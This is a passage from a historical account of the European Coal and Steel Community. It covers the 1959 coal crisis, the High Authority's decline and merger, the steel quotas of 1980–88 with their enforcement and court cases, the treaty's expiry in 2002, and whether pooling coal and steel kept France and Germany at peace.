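Jeanneney told the press that most ministers did not consider the crisis widespread and expected it to ease soon. They thought quotas would hold companies back, and he said that a supranational authority should not restrict the output of individual firms. He called the plan too *dirigiste*, meaning that it gave officials too much control of the industry. French officials had also hinted that they might disobey an order to cut production, because helping the Belgians this way meant "exporting unemployment into France". Italy mined less than a million tonnes a year and wanted to keep buying cheap American coal.

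CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997) says all six governments opposed direct intervention. Laybourn's account is more reliable on this point because he reported from Strasbourg the next day and described how individual ministers had voted. But the three governments in favour were not all enthusiastic. TIME reported that Luxembourg also wanted to keep buying American coal, and Shaev says the Dutch had refused to restrict imports.

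### National measures and aid for Belgium

The Belgian minister had warned that if the Council found no solution, Belgium would close its coal market to the rest of the Community. That evening the ministers agreed on emergency help. The High Authority's fund for Belgian miners on short time rose from $2 million to $5 million, enough to pay them an extra 20 per cent of their previous wages until September. The Belgian government could subsidise price cuts, and the High Authority would share the labour costs of closing pits gradually. The Council rejected its request to keep paying for Belgian stocks.

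Haute Autorité's *Proposition de compromis déposée par le représentant du gouvernement fédéral allemand* (1959) had set out West Germany's own proposed terms for this help. The other countries would look for buyers for another 2 to 3 million tonnes of Belgian coal. In return, Belgium would submit a plan for closing its permanently unprofitable mines, let the High Authority supervise it, and avoid measures that disrupted its neighbours' markets.

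The High Authority then regulated the Belgian market separately, while a stabilisation programme closed the least profitable pits and reduced output. Shaev says Belgian coal never entered the common market. In March 1960, workers from the Belgian industrial areas demonstrated against the closures, according to CVCE.

West Germany had started its own programme in 1958, which included state aid for the mines and, according to Shaev, production quotas, as well as the duty on coal and the tax on fuel oil. Belgium and France introduced national subsidies in the early 1960s. The treaty banned state aid, but in 1965 the High Authority approved what governments had been paying for seven years. By then it had little choice. The Court had ruled a German bonus for miners illegal in 1961, but according to Alter and Steinberg the High Authority needed until 1964 to get the German government to repeal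 it.

### Why the Council refused

CVCE mostly blames France, where Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958. He opposed supranational solutions in principle, and Jeanneney's remarks after the vote fit that view. But Jeanneney's proposal ten days earlier would have let the High Authority fine mining companies and issue binding recommendations on imports. France also could not have defeated the plan without West Germany.

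The German government said it feared a centrally controlled economy, and Ludwig Erhard, its economics minister, resisted production quotas. Erhard believed in free markets, but he protected German mines with duties and taxes. His government also accepted that the six countries needed to reduce imports together, and suggested a common tariff. It wanted to decide for itself how to intervene, rather than have the High Authority set legal limits for mines in the Ruhr.

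The third explanation is that quotas were the wrong remedy. They could not make coal cheaper than oil, and a six-month plan could not solve a problem that would last for decades. Outside Belgium, the proposed ceilings were so close to what the mines already expected to sell that they would have made little difference. The German objections to Article 58 were therefore sound, but they did not apply to the import limits. All six countries were buying more coal from outside the Community than they had in 1954 while Community coal piled up, and a common limit would have stopped each government from relying on its neighbours to cut imports.

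France and West Germany could reasonably object to the plan because its quotas were weak, but their wish to keep control better explains why they also refused binding import limits. Italy objected because it would have paid more for coal to protect other countries' mines. Dirk Spierenburg, a member of the High Authority, later told the Assembly committee that governments had feared setting a precedent for other industries, especially steel.

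The High Authority also bore some responsibility. It had misjudged the market and waited until the glut was severe before proposing firm measures. Several senior officials had left for the new Commissions in Brussels, and the remaining members often disagreed.

### The High Authority after 1959

Alter and Steinberg call the refusal "in some ways" the Community's "death knell". The refusal ended any realistic hope that the High Authority would manage the coal industry through the crisis. From 1960 the High Authority called for a common energy market. However, its powers covered coal but not oil, and it could not make governments adopt one.

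The High Authority could still act where it did not need the Council's concurrence. A year after the vote, it refused to authorise the single Ruhr sales company. In January 1964, after governments failed to agree on how to protect the steel market from cheap imports, it issued two recommendations that obliged them to charge duties of at least 9 per cent on steel from outside the Community. The French government objected to this use of supranational powers.

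Such interventions became rare. The Court heard an average of 31 coal and steel cases a year from 1958 to 1963, but about five or six a year from 1964 to 1969. Alter and Steinberg suggest that the High Authority was no longer making many decisions worth challenging.

### The treaties of Rome and the merger of 1967

Before the coal glut, the six governments had already decided against creating a second High Authority. In March 1957 they signed the Treaties of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community and Euratom, a separate community for nuclear energy. The French parliament's rejection of the defence treaty in 1954 had shown how hard it would be to win support for another strong supranational body. The refusal of 1959 confirmed the reluctance to create such bodies that the governments had shown in the new treaties.

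Each new Community had a Commission as its executive. In the Economic Community, the Commission generally proposed legislation and the Council of Ministers decided whether to adopt it. The Commission had some influence because ministers could amend its proposals only by unanimous vote. When the six set up a common agricultural policy in the 1960s, ministers fixed the farm prices, whereas the Paris treaty had let the High Authority cap coal prices after only consulting ministers. The Economic Community also had no levy like the High Authority's, and governments at first funded it through national contributions.

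In April 1965 the six governments signed a treaty giving the three Communities a single Council and a single Commission. In *Rapport sur le treizième rapport général d'activité de la C.E.C.A*, a report to the European Parliament, Thorn expected the new executive to be in place by the following year. The High Authority set out its ideas for the future in a document that became known as its "last will and testament". According to Alter and Steinberg, the governments declared that the coal and steel Community was important but would not work with the High Authority on the steel industry's problems.

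The merger took effect on 1 July 1967 and abolished the High Authority. The governments had merged the institutions but kept the three founding treaties separate, so the Paris treaty still applied to coal and steel. The Commission took over the High Authority's powers to collect the levy, make loans, inspect companies' books, fine companies, and rule on cartels and mergers.

The Commission's powers now depended on the industry. It could limit a steelworks' prices but not a carmaker's. In a slump it could also ask the Council to approve production quotas for steel, as the High Authority had done for coal.

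## Steel quotas from 1980 and the treaty's expiry in 2002

The Commission first used the treaty's quota power in October 1980, to deal with a surplus of steel. France, West Germany and Italy had refused quotas for coal twenty-one years earlier. Around 1970, European steelmakers had expanded because they expected demand to keep growing. From 1973 demand fell short of their expectations, and the mills competed for too few orders at prices that left many of them losing money. Britain, Denmark and Ireland had joined the Community in 1973, so the treaty now covered British steelworks, although the British Cabinet had declined to help negotiate it in 1950.

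### Voluntary limits, 1977–1980

The treaty required the Commission to prefer indirect measures. According to an editorial note to the European Commission's *EEC Commission Decision no. 962/77/ECSC* (1977), the Commission announced a common steel policy in December 1976, under which it would analyse supply and demand and oppose investments where it foresaw excess capacity. The decision set minimum prices for certain steel bars used to reinforce concrete.

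From January 1977, under the Simonet plan, the European Commission suggested a delivery figure for each company every quarter, and each company promised the Commission to keep to it. Its *Commission Decision of 18 July 1990* (1990), a cartel ruling that recounts this history, calls the promises unilateral. The companies did not make them to one another, probably because Article 65 prohibited agreements among producers.

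The voluntary limits did not stabilise the market, and in 1978 the Commission added the Davignon plan, named after Étienne Davignon, the Belgian commissioner for industry. The plan combined these limits with guide prices, minimum prices and protection against imports. Exporting countries agreed to restrain their steel sales to the Community, and the Commission set reference prices for imports and applied its anti-dumping rules more strictly.

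Each company gained from the limits only if the others kept to them. If most mills cut their deliveries and prices rose, a mill that ignored its limit could sell more at the higher price. Norman Tebbit, a British industry minister, described the system's breakdown to the Commons in January 1981 (Hansard 1981). Early in 1980 some people, especially in Germany, hoped that the crisis was easing. Producers outside Britain kept up their output, helped by a strike at British Steel. By the third quarter demand had dropped sharply and prices had slumped. Most producers were willing to accept the tighter limits the Commission asked for, but some, mainly German and Italian, were reluctant, and by then the producers no longer trusted one another.

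### The declaration of manifest crisis

In *Steel. Request for the Council's assent*, dated 6 October 1980, the European Commission asked ministers to approve compulsory quotas. "Assent" was the later English term for concurrence.

Eight of the nine governments agreed to the quotas. Britain would have preferred a voluntary system but thought it no longer possible. Margaret Thatcher's government favoured free markets, and John Cunningham, speaking for the Labour opposition, pointed out that it was now supporting "massive Government intervention". British Steel, the private steelmakers and the unions also backed the quotas.

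West Germany strongly opposed so much interference with its industry. It could not have blocked the proposal alone, because concurrence required only a majority. But the ministers met three times and compromised until West Germany accepted the quotas on 30 October. The Commission declared a manifest crisis the next day, and the quotas took effect at once. They were supposed to last until 30 June 1981.

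In 1959 only Belgium had been in deep trouble, but the steel slump hurt producers throughout the Community, many of whom had already tried and failed to restrain output.

### How the Commission set a firm's quota

The Commission allocated quotas to companies, not countries, as a minister explained in Hansard (1980). It aimed to cut the Community's crude steel output in the last quarter of 1980 to 14.2 per cent below its level a year earlier. Companies that made more than 6,000 tonnes a quarter received a quota for crude steel and one for each of four groups of rolled products. Smaller companies only had to report their output. The Commission exempted some products, including steel for tubes.

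In a case that Krupp brought, the Court's Advocate General, Gerhard Reischl, explained how the Commission calculated a company's quota (Reischl (1981), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl*). For each month of the quarter, the Commission compared the same month in the three years from July 1977 to June 1980 and picked the one in which the company had rolled the most steel across the four product groups. The company's output in the three chosen months became its reference output. The Commission then subtracted a percentage, which differed between product groups.

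Suppose a steelworks made 34,000 tonnes of hot-rolled strip in its best October (1979), 33,000 in its best November (1978) and 33,000 in its best December (1979). Its reference output would be 100,000 tonnes, and a 20 per cent cut would leave a quota of 80,000 tonnes for the quarter.

The company also faced a limit on sales within the Community. If 70 per cent of its deliveries had gone to Community buyers in its best twelve months, no more than 70 per cent could go to them now. On deliveries of 80,000 tonnes, that meant at most 56,000 for the Community, with the rest for export. Without this rule, companies could have diverted their exports to the common market and pushed prices down again.

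The rules allowed a margin of 3 per cent on a product group, or 2,400 tonnes in this example. A company that had not used up its quota could carry part of it into the next quarter. The usual fine for exceeding a quota was 75 ECU a tonne. The ECU was the Community's unit of account, worth about 61 pence in early 1983. If the Commission found 2,000 tonnes of punishable excess, the steelworks would pay 150,000 ECU, although the treaty allowed the Commission to fine it up to the full value of that steel.

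A company could ask for a higher reference if new plant had raised its capacity by more than 15 per cent, or for relief if it had exceptional problems. Krupp applied for a higher reference after it started up another furnace at its strip mill. The Commission first calculated an increase of 9.35 per cent and refused, but for the next quarter it found 16.98 per cent and agreed. Krupp also complained that its quota notices had come out of a computer centre, apparently without a signature on the original. Reischl did not think this mattered, because the published rules left no room for discretion and the company could check the arithmetic itself.

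The cuts became much deeper as the slump went on. The European Commission's *Commission Decision No 379/83/ECSC* (1983) includes these for the second quarter of 1983:

| Product | Cut in production | Cut in deliveries within the Community |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-rolled strip | 49% | 47% |
| Cold-rolled sheet | 45% | 40% |
| Galvanised sheet | 24% | 27% |
| Wire rod | 39% | 42% |
| Reinforcing bars | 46% | 52% |
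| Merchant bars (small standard sections) | 41% | 48% |

These percentages were deducted from past output, so a mill that had already lost orders did not have to halve its current production. Even so, a year earlier the cut for reinforcing bars had been high enough for the Commission to amend its rules. *Commission Decision No 533/82/ECSC* (1982) explains that small firms that made little else could not offset the cut with other products.

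### Inspection and fines

The Commission recruited inspectors and specified which records companies had to keep. According to a European Commission decision, these included a numbered book of every cast (a batch of molten steel), daily production by machine and shift, stock movements and a log of the workforce. Companies also had to produce their invoices for raw materials, electricity, gas, fuel oil and oxygen. These invoices could help inspectors detect a cast that a manager had left out of the book, because the furnace would still have used electricity or oxygen.

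The Commission tightened these controls twice. From the end of 1982 it required companies to declare their deliveries country by country, and a year later it also required production certificates and other documents with each delivery. These additions suggest that checks at the steelworks had not been enough.

Hansard (1983) lists eighteen companies that the Commission had fined for exceeding their quotas by February 1983, and a nineteenth fined for failing to declare its output. Of the eighteen, eleven were Italian, four German, and one each Belgian, French and Dutch. The fines for overproduction came to about 45.6 million ECU, of which Klöckner, a German steelmaker, owed 33.4 million. At 75 ECU a tonne, Klöckner's fine corresponds to 445,000 tonnes of excess output, though the Commission could charge more per tonne if a company exceeded its quota by more than 10 per cent.

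Most of the other fines were small. Lucchini, an Italian company with three plants, owed 411,600 ECU for exceeding its quota by 5,488 tonnes, according to a second opinion, *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl* (Reischl, 1983). The Commission fined another Italian firm, San Carlo, 82.5 ECU a tonne for exceeding its quota by more than 10 per cent. According to Court of Justice papers, it could have charged more but took the firm's poor finances into account.

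### Klöckner and Thyssen in court

Klöckner sued repeatedly. In the Court of Justice's *Klöckner-Werke v Commission* (1982), it argued that the Council had not properly assented to the quotas and that the Commission had ignored illegal subsidies to other steelmakers. It also said the Commission should have guaranteed it a minimum level of activity and taken account of its real capacity. The formula was weak on this last point, because a company whose mill had stood half idle between 1977 and 1980 received a low reference, however modern the mill was.

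In October 1981 the Commission refused to raise Klöckner's quotas and, nine days later, fined it. Klöckner challenged both decisions in the Court of Justice's *Klöcknerwerke v Commission* (1983) and alleged that the Commission had broken a promise not to fine it. It pleaded necessity in another case, *Klöckner-Werke v Commission* (1983). Neither case seems to have freed Klöckner from paying, since Davignon brought the Commission an agreement on how it would settle its fines (Publications Office of the EU, *Vereinbarung über die Zahlung von Bussgeldern durch die KLÖCKNER-WERKE AG*).

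Thyssen's dispute concerned only 3,851 tonnes of strip, which it had supplied to a maker of electrical sheet. In the Court of Justice's *Thyssen v Commission* (1983), the company argued that the market for this product was stable, so no crisis existed there. The Commission answered that it had to judge the steel market as a whole. If it limited only the products that were hard to sell, companies that made the popular ones would escape the limits. But it conceded that it had later found reasons to exempt strip for electrical sheet. It had also miscalculated Thyssen's first quota. The correct figure was 68,035 tonnes higher, and the Commission did not notify the company of it until two weeks before the quarter ended.

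The Commission also depended on the Council for some corrections to the quotas. It came to think that certain companies had an unfair ratio between what they were allowed to produce and what they were allowed to sell in the Community. It left the ratio unchanged because the Council had not assented, and the Community's judges later held it liable for the resulting losses.

### Closures, jobs and state aid

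A quota limited a mill's steel output but did not close the mill, so the owner still had to pay for idle furnaces. Governments covered many of the losses with subsidies, which the treaty banned. The Commission's 1979 draft rules on steel aid would have let it order companies to repay illegal subsidies. Governments had that power removed and left the Commission with the slow procedure against states under Article 88, according to Hansard's *steel industry state aids*.

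In June 1981 ministers agreed that governments should phase out such aid and, in the meantime, link it to cuts in capacity (Hansard (1981)). They also discussed whether to end compulsory quotas for most products. Producers could not agree on voluntary limits for reinforcing and merchant bars, so the Commission extended the quotas for these with the Council's assent (Hansard (1981), in another debate). Quotas for hot-rolled strip also remained compulsory.

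The Commission used the aid rules to demand closures. In July 1983 the European Parliament, the successor to the Assembly, asked the Commission to review its latest capacity cuts. Frans Andriessen, the competition commissioner, refused because the cuts were "decisions, not proposals" (Press' *Steel review rejected* (1983)).

Closures were hardest on towns with few other employers, as had already happened at Consett and Shotton in Britain before ministers agreed the 1981 aid rules. A 1980 Commission paper put job losses in France and Britain alone at 58,000. The Community helped pay redundant steelworkers' incomes for up to two and a half years and lent money to firms that would hire them. The levy could not cover everything the Commission wanted to spend, and governments objected to raising it. In December 1980 the Council refused to provide 112 million units of account for extra social measures,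 though ministers agreed to extend these measures the following June.

### Did the quotas work?

The emergency steel quotas of 1980 lasted nearly eight years. Tebbit saw some signs of recovering prices in January 1981, but according to the European Commission, the market kept deteriorating through 1984 and 1985. In February 1988 the Commission was still setting cuts for the next quarter (*Commission Decision No 480/88/ECSC*, 1988), and the quotas ended on 30 June that year.

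On one reading, the quotas held because most producers and governments wanted them, and needed the Commission only to stop the others from cheating. The producers' behaviour supports this. Cold-rolled stainless steel never came under the compulsory scheme, so its makers wrote private quota agreements in 1983 and 1986. Four days after the makers signed the first, Davignon and Andriessen warned the steel companies not to use the anti-crisis measures as an excuse for cartels. The 1986 agreement gave each company a percentage of the market, as the 1926 steel cartel had done for each country. Members had to deposit a guarantee and, after the first quarter, pay 250 ECU for each excess tonne, more than three times the Commission's usual fine. Krupp and a Thyssen subsidiary signed.

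Makers of steel beams likewise divided up markets and fixed prices. In February 1994 the European Commission fined sixteen companies a total of about 104 million ECU, Fagan and Lambert reported in *British Steel hit with pounds 25m fine*. For the most part, it fined them only for what they had done after 30 June 1988, when the compulsory quotas ended.

The quotas may instead have delayed adjustment. They divided the market according to past output, so an efficient mill could not take orders from a less efficient one by charging less, and a subsidised mill kept its share. Stainless steelmakers also closed plants and merged in these years without compulsory quotas, though private agreements limited competition between them for part of the time.

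The rules allowed some flexibility. Profitable companies that had already reduced their output could get a higher reference figure, and from 1983 companies could sell quotas to each other after notifying the Commission. In *Cockerill-Sambre v Commission* (1987), the Court of Justice insisted that buyers respect the quarterly limits so that the Commission could keep track.

The first reading better explains why the quotas survived. Fines alone could hardly have sustained them for eight years if the main producers and governments had opposed them. The quotas probably slowed the shift to lower-cost mills, but subsidies did more to keep high-cost mills open. The quotas also gave the Commission time to demand closures in return for aid.

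### The end of the treaty

The Commission never declared another manifest crisis. When steelmakers were again in trouble in the early 1990s, governments turned to subsidies. In December 1993 ministers approved aid for steelmakers in Germany, Italy, Spain and Portugal. The British opposition put the aid at £5 billion (Hansard, 1994).

By then governments were discussing what to do with the treaty, which had come into force in July 1952 with a fifty-year term. They let it expire on 23 July 2002. The powers to tax coal and steel production, cap prices, impose quotas and share out scarce supplies lapsed with it. Coal and steel came under the European Community's general rules on trade, competition and state aid, which had no equivalent of Article 58. A protocol to the Treaty of Nice dealt with the remaining money and kept a research fund for the two industries. The Commission, the Court and the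 Parliament, which had grown out of the coal and steel institutions, continued under the other treaties.

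## Did pooling make war materially impossible?

France and West Germany stayed at peace throughout the fifty years of the Paris treaty. How much credit the Community deserves depends on what Schuman's promise means. Taken literally, it means that neither country could have armed for war because the High Authority controlled its coal and steel. On a looser reading, it means that years of running the two industries together changed what governments, companies and unions wanted. Supporters also expected the common market to make all six countries richer, giving each more to lose from war.

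### What the High Authority could physically prevent

The High Authority could not have stopped a government that had decided on war. It did not own the mines and mills, and it had no power to block sales of steel to arms factories. Its inspectors might have warned the other members, but a government preparing for war could have shut them out.

The treaty set no ceiling on German output either. According to Poelmans, in *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries Under the ECSC*, the Community's main aim was to stop West German coal and steel from ever regaining their pre-war capacity, and many people may have hoped for that. But Flandin pointed out that the treaty called for the most rational distribution of production at the highest productivity, which favoured the Ruhr, the cheapest producer.

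The Allies had physically limited German industry with a ceiling on steel, which they lifted when the Community was set up. Kriesberg (1960), in *German Businessmen and Union Leaders and the Schuman Plan*, found that German businessmen counted this among the Community's benefits, although some thought the Allies would have lifted the ceiling anyway.

Dependence on a neighbour's minerals did not guarantee peace either, as the war of 1914 had shown. France also came to depend less on German coke in the 1950s, because American coking coal became plentiful and cheap. Alter and Steinberg conclude that access to German coking coal, France's main economic reason for founding the Community, turned out to matter little.

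### Who supervised West German arms

A separate organisation, Western European Union, supervised weapons. Britain and the six Community states created it by revising the Brussels Treaty, a 1948 defence pact, after the French National Assembly rejected the European defence treaty in August 1954. NATO's *Documents relating to the revision and extension of the Brussels Treaty* reproduces the protocols they signed that October. West Germany promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It made the same promise about guided and long-range missiles, certain naval mines, larger warships and strategic bombers, but the Union's Council could relax this second group of limits by a two-thirds vote if NATO's supreme commander recommended it.

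The protocols came into force on 6 May 1955 and created an Agency for the Control of Armaments. Its remit hardly overlapped with the High Authority's:

| | High Authority | Agency for the Control of Armaments |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Production and sale of coal and steel | Production and stocks of listed weapons and their main parts |
| Area | The European territories of the six Community states | The mainland European territories of the seven Western European Union states |
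| Inspections | Company records, with the rights of national tax officers | Irregular test checks at arms plants, and at depots and forces outside NATO command |
| Response to a breach | Fined the company | Reported to a council of governments, which decided by majority vote |

The Agency's rules required it to direct its checks to finished weapons and components, "and not to processes", and to leave civilian goods alone. Its inspectors could count tank turrets but could not inspect ordinary steel production. Neither the Agency nor the High Authority could trace steel from the furnace to a finished weapon.

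The Agency carried out 20 inspections in West Germany in 1960, 18 in 1961 and 22 in 1962 (Hansard, 1963). Several were at missile depots, units and factories. In May 1960 a British minister, David Ormsby-Gore, told the Commons that the Agency had found no forbidden production (Hansard, 1960). One member asked whether the whole business was "just a farce", because West Germany had not ratified a convention that would allow surprise visits to private arms factories. Another minister admitted that no member state had ratified it, but said consent for such visits had always been given so far (Hansard, *Armaments supervision*).

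The limits were also negotiable. By December 1959 West Germany had asked for three changes, and one of the resulting amendments excluded guided anti-tank missiles from the ban (Hansard 1959). Ormsby-Gore acknowledged that allies and political opponents needed different controls. The inspections probably reassured West Germany's neighbours, but West Germany was already their ally.

NATO restrained West Germany more than pooling did. A footnote in the Foreign Office's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955) gives the German force levels as twelve divisions, about 1,350 aircraft and a light coastal navy. These were ceilings for the forces West Germany placed under NATO's supreme commander, who also inspected those forces. Any increase above the ceilings needed the unanimous approval of the Brussels Treaty's members, and the High Authority had no part in setting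 or enforcing them.

### Did loyalties shift?

The political scientist Ernst Haas based his theory of integration, later called neofunctionalism, on the Community's first years. According to Alter and Steinberg, he expected the companies, unions and workers that gained from the High Authority's policies to support it and to see their futures as tied to its success. Other industries would then ask for the same treatment, which he called spillover. Power would move from national governments to European institutions without anyone having to win a major argument about sovereignty. In 1958 Haas concluded that this had already begun, citing the High Authority's influence, the growing trade in steel among the six countries, and the interest groups that had started to organise across borders.

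Kriesberg's interviews allow a small test of this theory. In 1956 and 1957 he questioned about thirty German business and union leaders in coal and steel. Of the eleven union leaders he could classify, eight had opposed the Community at first but now approved of it, and three had approved all along. The business leaders had moved slightly the other way. Of the sixteen he classified, eight were still favourable, five had become less favourable, two had always been opposed, and one had become more favourable.

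The union leaders had gained from the Community. Its Consultative Committee gave them a say in international economic policy for the first time, the High Authority paid for miners' housing, and its wage studies helped them bargain with German employers. Businessmen had to share power they had held alone, and complained about forms, regulations and the levy. Many could not at first say what difference the Community had made to their companies. Kriesberg found that people judged the Community mainly by its effect on their organisation and their own job. Their sense of being European, or even German, mattered less.

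Kriesberg found one effect that closely fits Haas's theory. The people who took part most in the Community's work thought best of it, and national union leaders, who were more involved than local ones, were also more favourable. The unions had not chosen their national leaders for their views on the Community, so this was probably not just because enthusiasts volunteered. He thought that hearing the French make the same complaints as the Germans made people less sure that Germany was being cheated.

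But the change did not go very deep. When Kriesberg made them choose between a West Germany united with Western Europe and a neutral, reunified Germany, most union leaders chose reunification. His sample was small and included nobody from France, and he relied on people's memories of what they had thought in 1951. The Social Democrats, whom most of the union leaders supported, had also stopped attacking the Community by then, though Kriesberg did not think this explained the whole shift.

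The economic historian Alan Milward explained integration without assuming any change of loyalty. He argued that governments gave up control of a few policies to rescue the nation-state, because common arrangements helped them provide the jobs, growth and welfare voters expected. Belgian coal fits this account, since the Belgian government used the Community's money to soften closures it would have had to make anyway. So does the steel crisis of the 1980s, when, according to Alter and Steinberg, governments handed the problem to the Commission partly so that politicians could blame unelected officials for closures. Governments were also willing to grant such large powers because those powers would end when the treaty expired in 2002.

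For most of the years before 1974, however, the large countries found the Community less useful than Milward's account suggests. France lent cheaply to its steelmakers and arranged mergers among them. West Germany gave its firms tax credits and easy loans, and resisted the treaty's anti-cartel rules. Alter and Steinberg therefore call the Community "mainly a paper tiger". They say governments preferred separate national markets and let the High Authority act only when it suited them. They find it ironic that only the High Authority was really held to the rules, because companies and governments kept taking it to court.

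Haas and William Diebold, an American economist who published his own study in 1959, drew opposite conclusions from the High Authority's decision in 1954 to relax its rules on steel price lists. Haas saw a flexible institution, while Diebold saw one that could not enforce its rules. The Court's ruling against the change supports Haas's belief that the institutions had real power, but the mills had disregarded the rules before the change, which supports Diebold's view.

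Conditions were most favorable to Haas's theory in the 1980s, when steelmakers and unions had European associations that bargained with the Commission over prices and output, much as he had expected. Many observers thought governments would want more of this. But when steel went into recession again in the early 1990s, governments refused to give the Commission the same role. Alter and Steinberg conclude that there had never been a constituency for integration itself, only constituencies for or against particular policies.

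The habits that lasted were mostly legal. The negotiators of the European Economic Community started from the text of the Paris treaty and kept its procedure for preliminary rulings, in which a national court asks the European Court to interpret Community law before deciding a case. Alter and Steinberg consider this procedure extremely important for the later European Union. The Coal and Steel Community's institutions therefore did change how European states dealt with one another, but through a later treaty rather than through coal and steel.

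### Other reasons for peace

France and West Germany had several other reasons not to fight, and most of them began before the High Authority or alongside it.

American troops were already in Germany when Schuman made his proposal, and NATO had existed for a year. West Germany had no army until 1955, so it could not have attacked France before then, whoever controlled its steel. Afterwards its divisions served under NATO command, and Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent. To attack a neighbour, West Germany would have had to break from that command while allied soldiers were stationed on its territory.

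Both countries faced a more urgent danger from the Soviet Union. Flandin wrote in 1951 that the Americans' top priority was to protect West Germany from a Russian takeover, and that the coal and steel plan helped by making joint defence easier. Poelmans also lists keeping West Germany out of Soviet hands among the Community's aims. The Soviet threat may explain much of the cooperation as well as the peace. Kriesberg thought further integration would depend largely on the same factors that had produced the Community, including American and Soviet policy.

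Nuclear weapons made the prospect of any large war in Europe much worse. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), West Germans came to realise that using them would turn their country into a battlefield and kill hundreds of thousands of people. Nuclear weapons also made steel less important militarily. Armies still needed it for tanks and guns, but a country could now threaten an enemy with destruction without the Ruhr's output. Coal was also losing importance as oil and gas replaced it.

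The effect of democracy is harder to assess. France and West Germany both had elected governments after 1949, and democracies have rarely gone to war with each other. But both countries were also democracies in 1923, when France sent troops into the Ruhr to collect coal. In the 1950s they also had a common enemy, an American guarantee and a coal agreement that both had signed voluntarily.

Britain is the closest available comparison because it fought Germany in both world wars but stayed out of the Community until 1973. It was in NATO and Western European Union, and it too remained at peace with West Germany. A former enemy could therefore live peacefully with West Germany without joining the Community. The comparison is imperfect because Britain did not share a land border with Germany or depend on Ruhr coke, and those were the problems Schuman wanted to solve.

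The length of the peace shows that something changed, but not what caused the change. France and Germany went to war three times in the 75 years from 1870 to 1945, which is an average risk of 4 per cent a year. If that risk had continued after 1952, the chance of fifty years of peace would have been about 13 per cent. This calculation is crude because the risk varied from year to year, and 43 years of peace had come before the war of 1914. But even a much better estimate could not divide the credit between NATO, nuclear weapons and the High Authority, because they all existed at the same time.

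A single case can still rule out some explanations. The High Authority's powers were not enough to prevent rearmament, and the peace did not end when those powers lapsed. But we cannot tell from this case how likely war would have been if France had never made its offer, because there is no second Western Europe, with the same allies and enemies but no Schuman Plan, to compare it with.

### Trade, prices and growth

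The economic claim has the same problem, because the Community's first years coincided with a boom. Haas took the growing trade in coal and steel among the six as evidence that a common market existed. Diebold, looking at the years to 1958, found little sign that the Community itself had changed the pattern of production or trade. Gillingham agreed three decades later in *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe, 1945–1955*. Alter and Steinberg quote his judgment that the Community's economic impact "was slight" and that few of its policies had a demonstrable effect.

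Growing trade is weak evidence on its own, because trade in most goods was growing. One could isolate the Community's effect by comparing its products with goods it did not cover. Suppose steel trade among the six doubled in a decade when their trade in other manufactured goods rose by 80 per cent. The common market would then explain at most the remaining 20 percentage points, and only if steel trade would otherwise have grown at the same rate as trade in the other goods. One could also compare steel producers inside the Community with those in Britain or Austria. Events such as the Suez crisis and the fall in freight rates would complicate both comparisons, because they affected coal and steel more than other products.

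The judgments of Diebold and Gillingham are plausible because opening the market changed less than it seemed to. Alter and Steinberg say that no tariffs or quotas were protecting the markets in early 1953, so the vote to abolish them was mainly symbolic. That is probably too sweeping, since Kriesberg's interviewees said that mines around Aachen, near the Dutch and Belgian borders, had gained from the end of coal tariffs, and that manufacturers in southern Germany could probably buy cheaper steel from France.

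Price competition changed even less. A report to the Council of Europe's assembly (PACE) says governments abolished their maximum steel prices when the common market opened, but Alter and Steinberg say the French government kept controlling domestic prices, in breach of the treaty. Steelmakers also kept fixing prices among themselves, according to CVCE (1997). Freight charges still favoured local producers in some places, and German steelmakers spent five years in legal disputes over Italy's failure to publish its lorry rates.

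Italy was the clearest success. Its steel output grew from 3 million tonnes in 1951 to more than 9 million in 1961 and 12.7 million in 1965. But this growth came partly through exceptions to the common market. The Italian government paid for much of it with heavy public investment and subsidised scrap, and the treaty let Italy keep its tariffs for the first five years. The High Authority's scheme for sharing the cost of imported scrap probably helped too, because Italian mills depended on scrap. Belgium had a similar period of protection but used it to much less effect. According to CVCE, it never fully modernised the mines of Wallonia.

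Differences in efficiency also survived. In 1966, thirteen years after the steel market opened, French firms needed 16.4 hours of labour to make a tonne of steel, against 12.7 in West Germany and 10.0 in Italy. Strong competition across borders should have forced the slowest mills to catch up or close. Without figures for 1953, it is impossible to say whether the gap had narrowed. Alter and Steinberg attribute the difference partly to the French government's decision to keep uncompetitive firms in business.

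Some of the Community's benefits, such as workers' housing and retraining, would not show up in trade figures. They were useful but small compared with the growth of Western Europe's economies in those years. The Community probably did not make its members so much richer that the added wealth alone would have kept them at peace.

### Equal terms in the Ruhr

A better argument for the Community is that the Paris treaty replaced one-sided control of the Ruhr with rules that applied equally to every member's firms. On this view, the Community's main achievement was this settlement, regardless of how the High Authority later used its powers.

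Gillingham thought the Community's economic effects were negligible, but he credited the Schuman Plan with tying West Germany to the West and with the Franco-German partnership. Alter and Steinberg quote his conclusion that the plan "ended the competitive bids for heavy industry domination" that had ruined every large attempt to reorganise the continent since 1918.

Kriesberg's German interviewees, especially the businessmen, had hoped above all that the plan would give Germany political equality with France and end the Ruhr Authority and the steel limits. Some believed that Germany was paying more than its share, but they accepted this because the country was prosperous and, as they put it, "we lost the war." In 1954 the members of the Brussels Treaty also made a gesture toward equality, replacing a reference in the treaty's preamble to a possible renewal of German aggression with a promise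 to encourage the integration of Europe.

Even Flandin's objections support this reading. He complained in 1951 that Germany had got rid of Allied control of the Ruhr and would use the Community to achieve the industrial supremacy it had failed to win in two wars. He was right about the first point, but German firms did not dominate the European market. France also had less reason to fear a strong Ruhr than he thought. The Saar, a coal and steel district that France had tied to its own economy after 1945, joined West Germany in 1957 after a vote by its inhabitants and a treaty between the two governments. In 1919, by contrast, the victors had taken such districts from Germany.

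Weak enforcement made the Community a disappointing regulator, but it may have helped European integration. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* argues that the safeguards against a single coal sales agency and against steelworks owning mines proved unnecessary and unenforceable, and that this may partly explain why the first attempt at integration succeeded. Strict enforcement could have made German industry hate the Community as much as it had hated the Ruhr Authority. Alter and Steinberg add that by overlooking violations, the High Authority may have reassured governments that further integration was safe.

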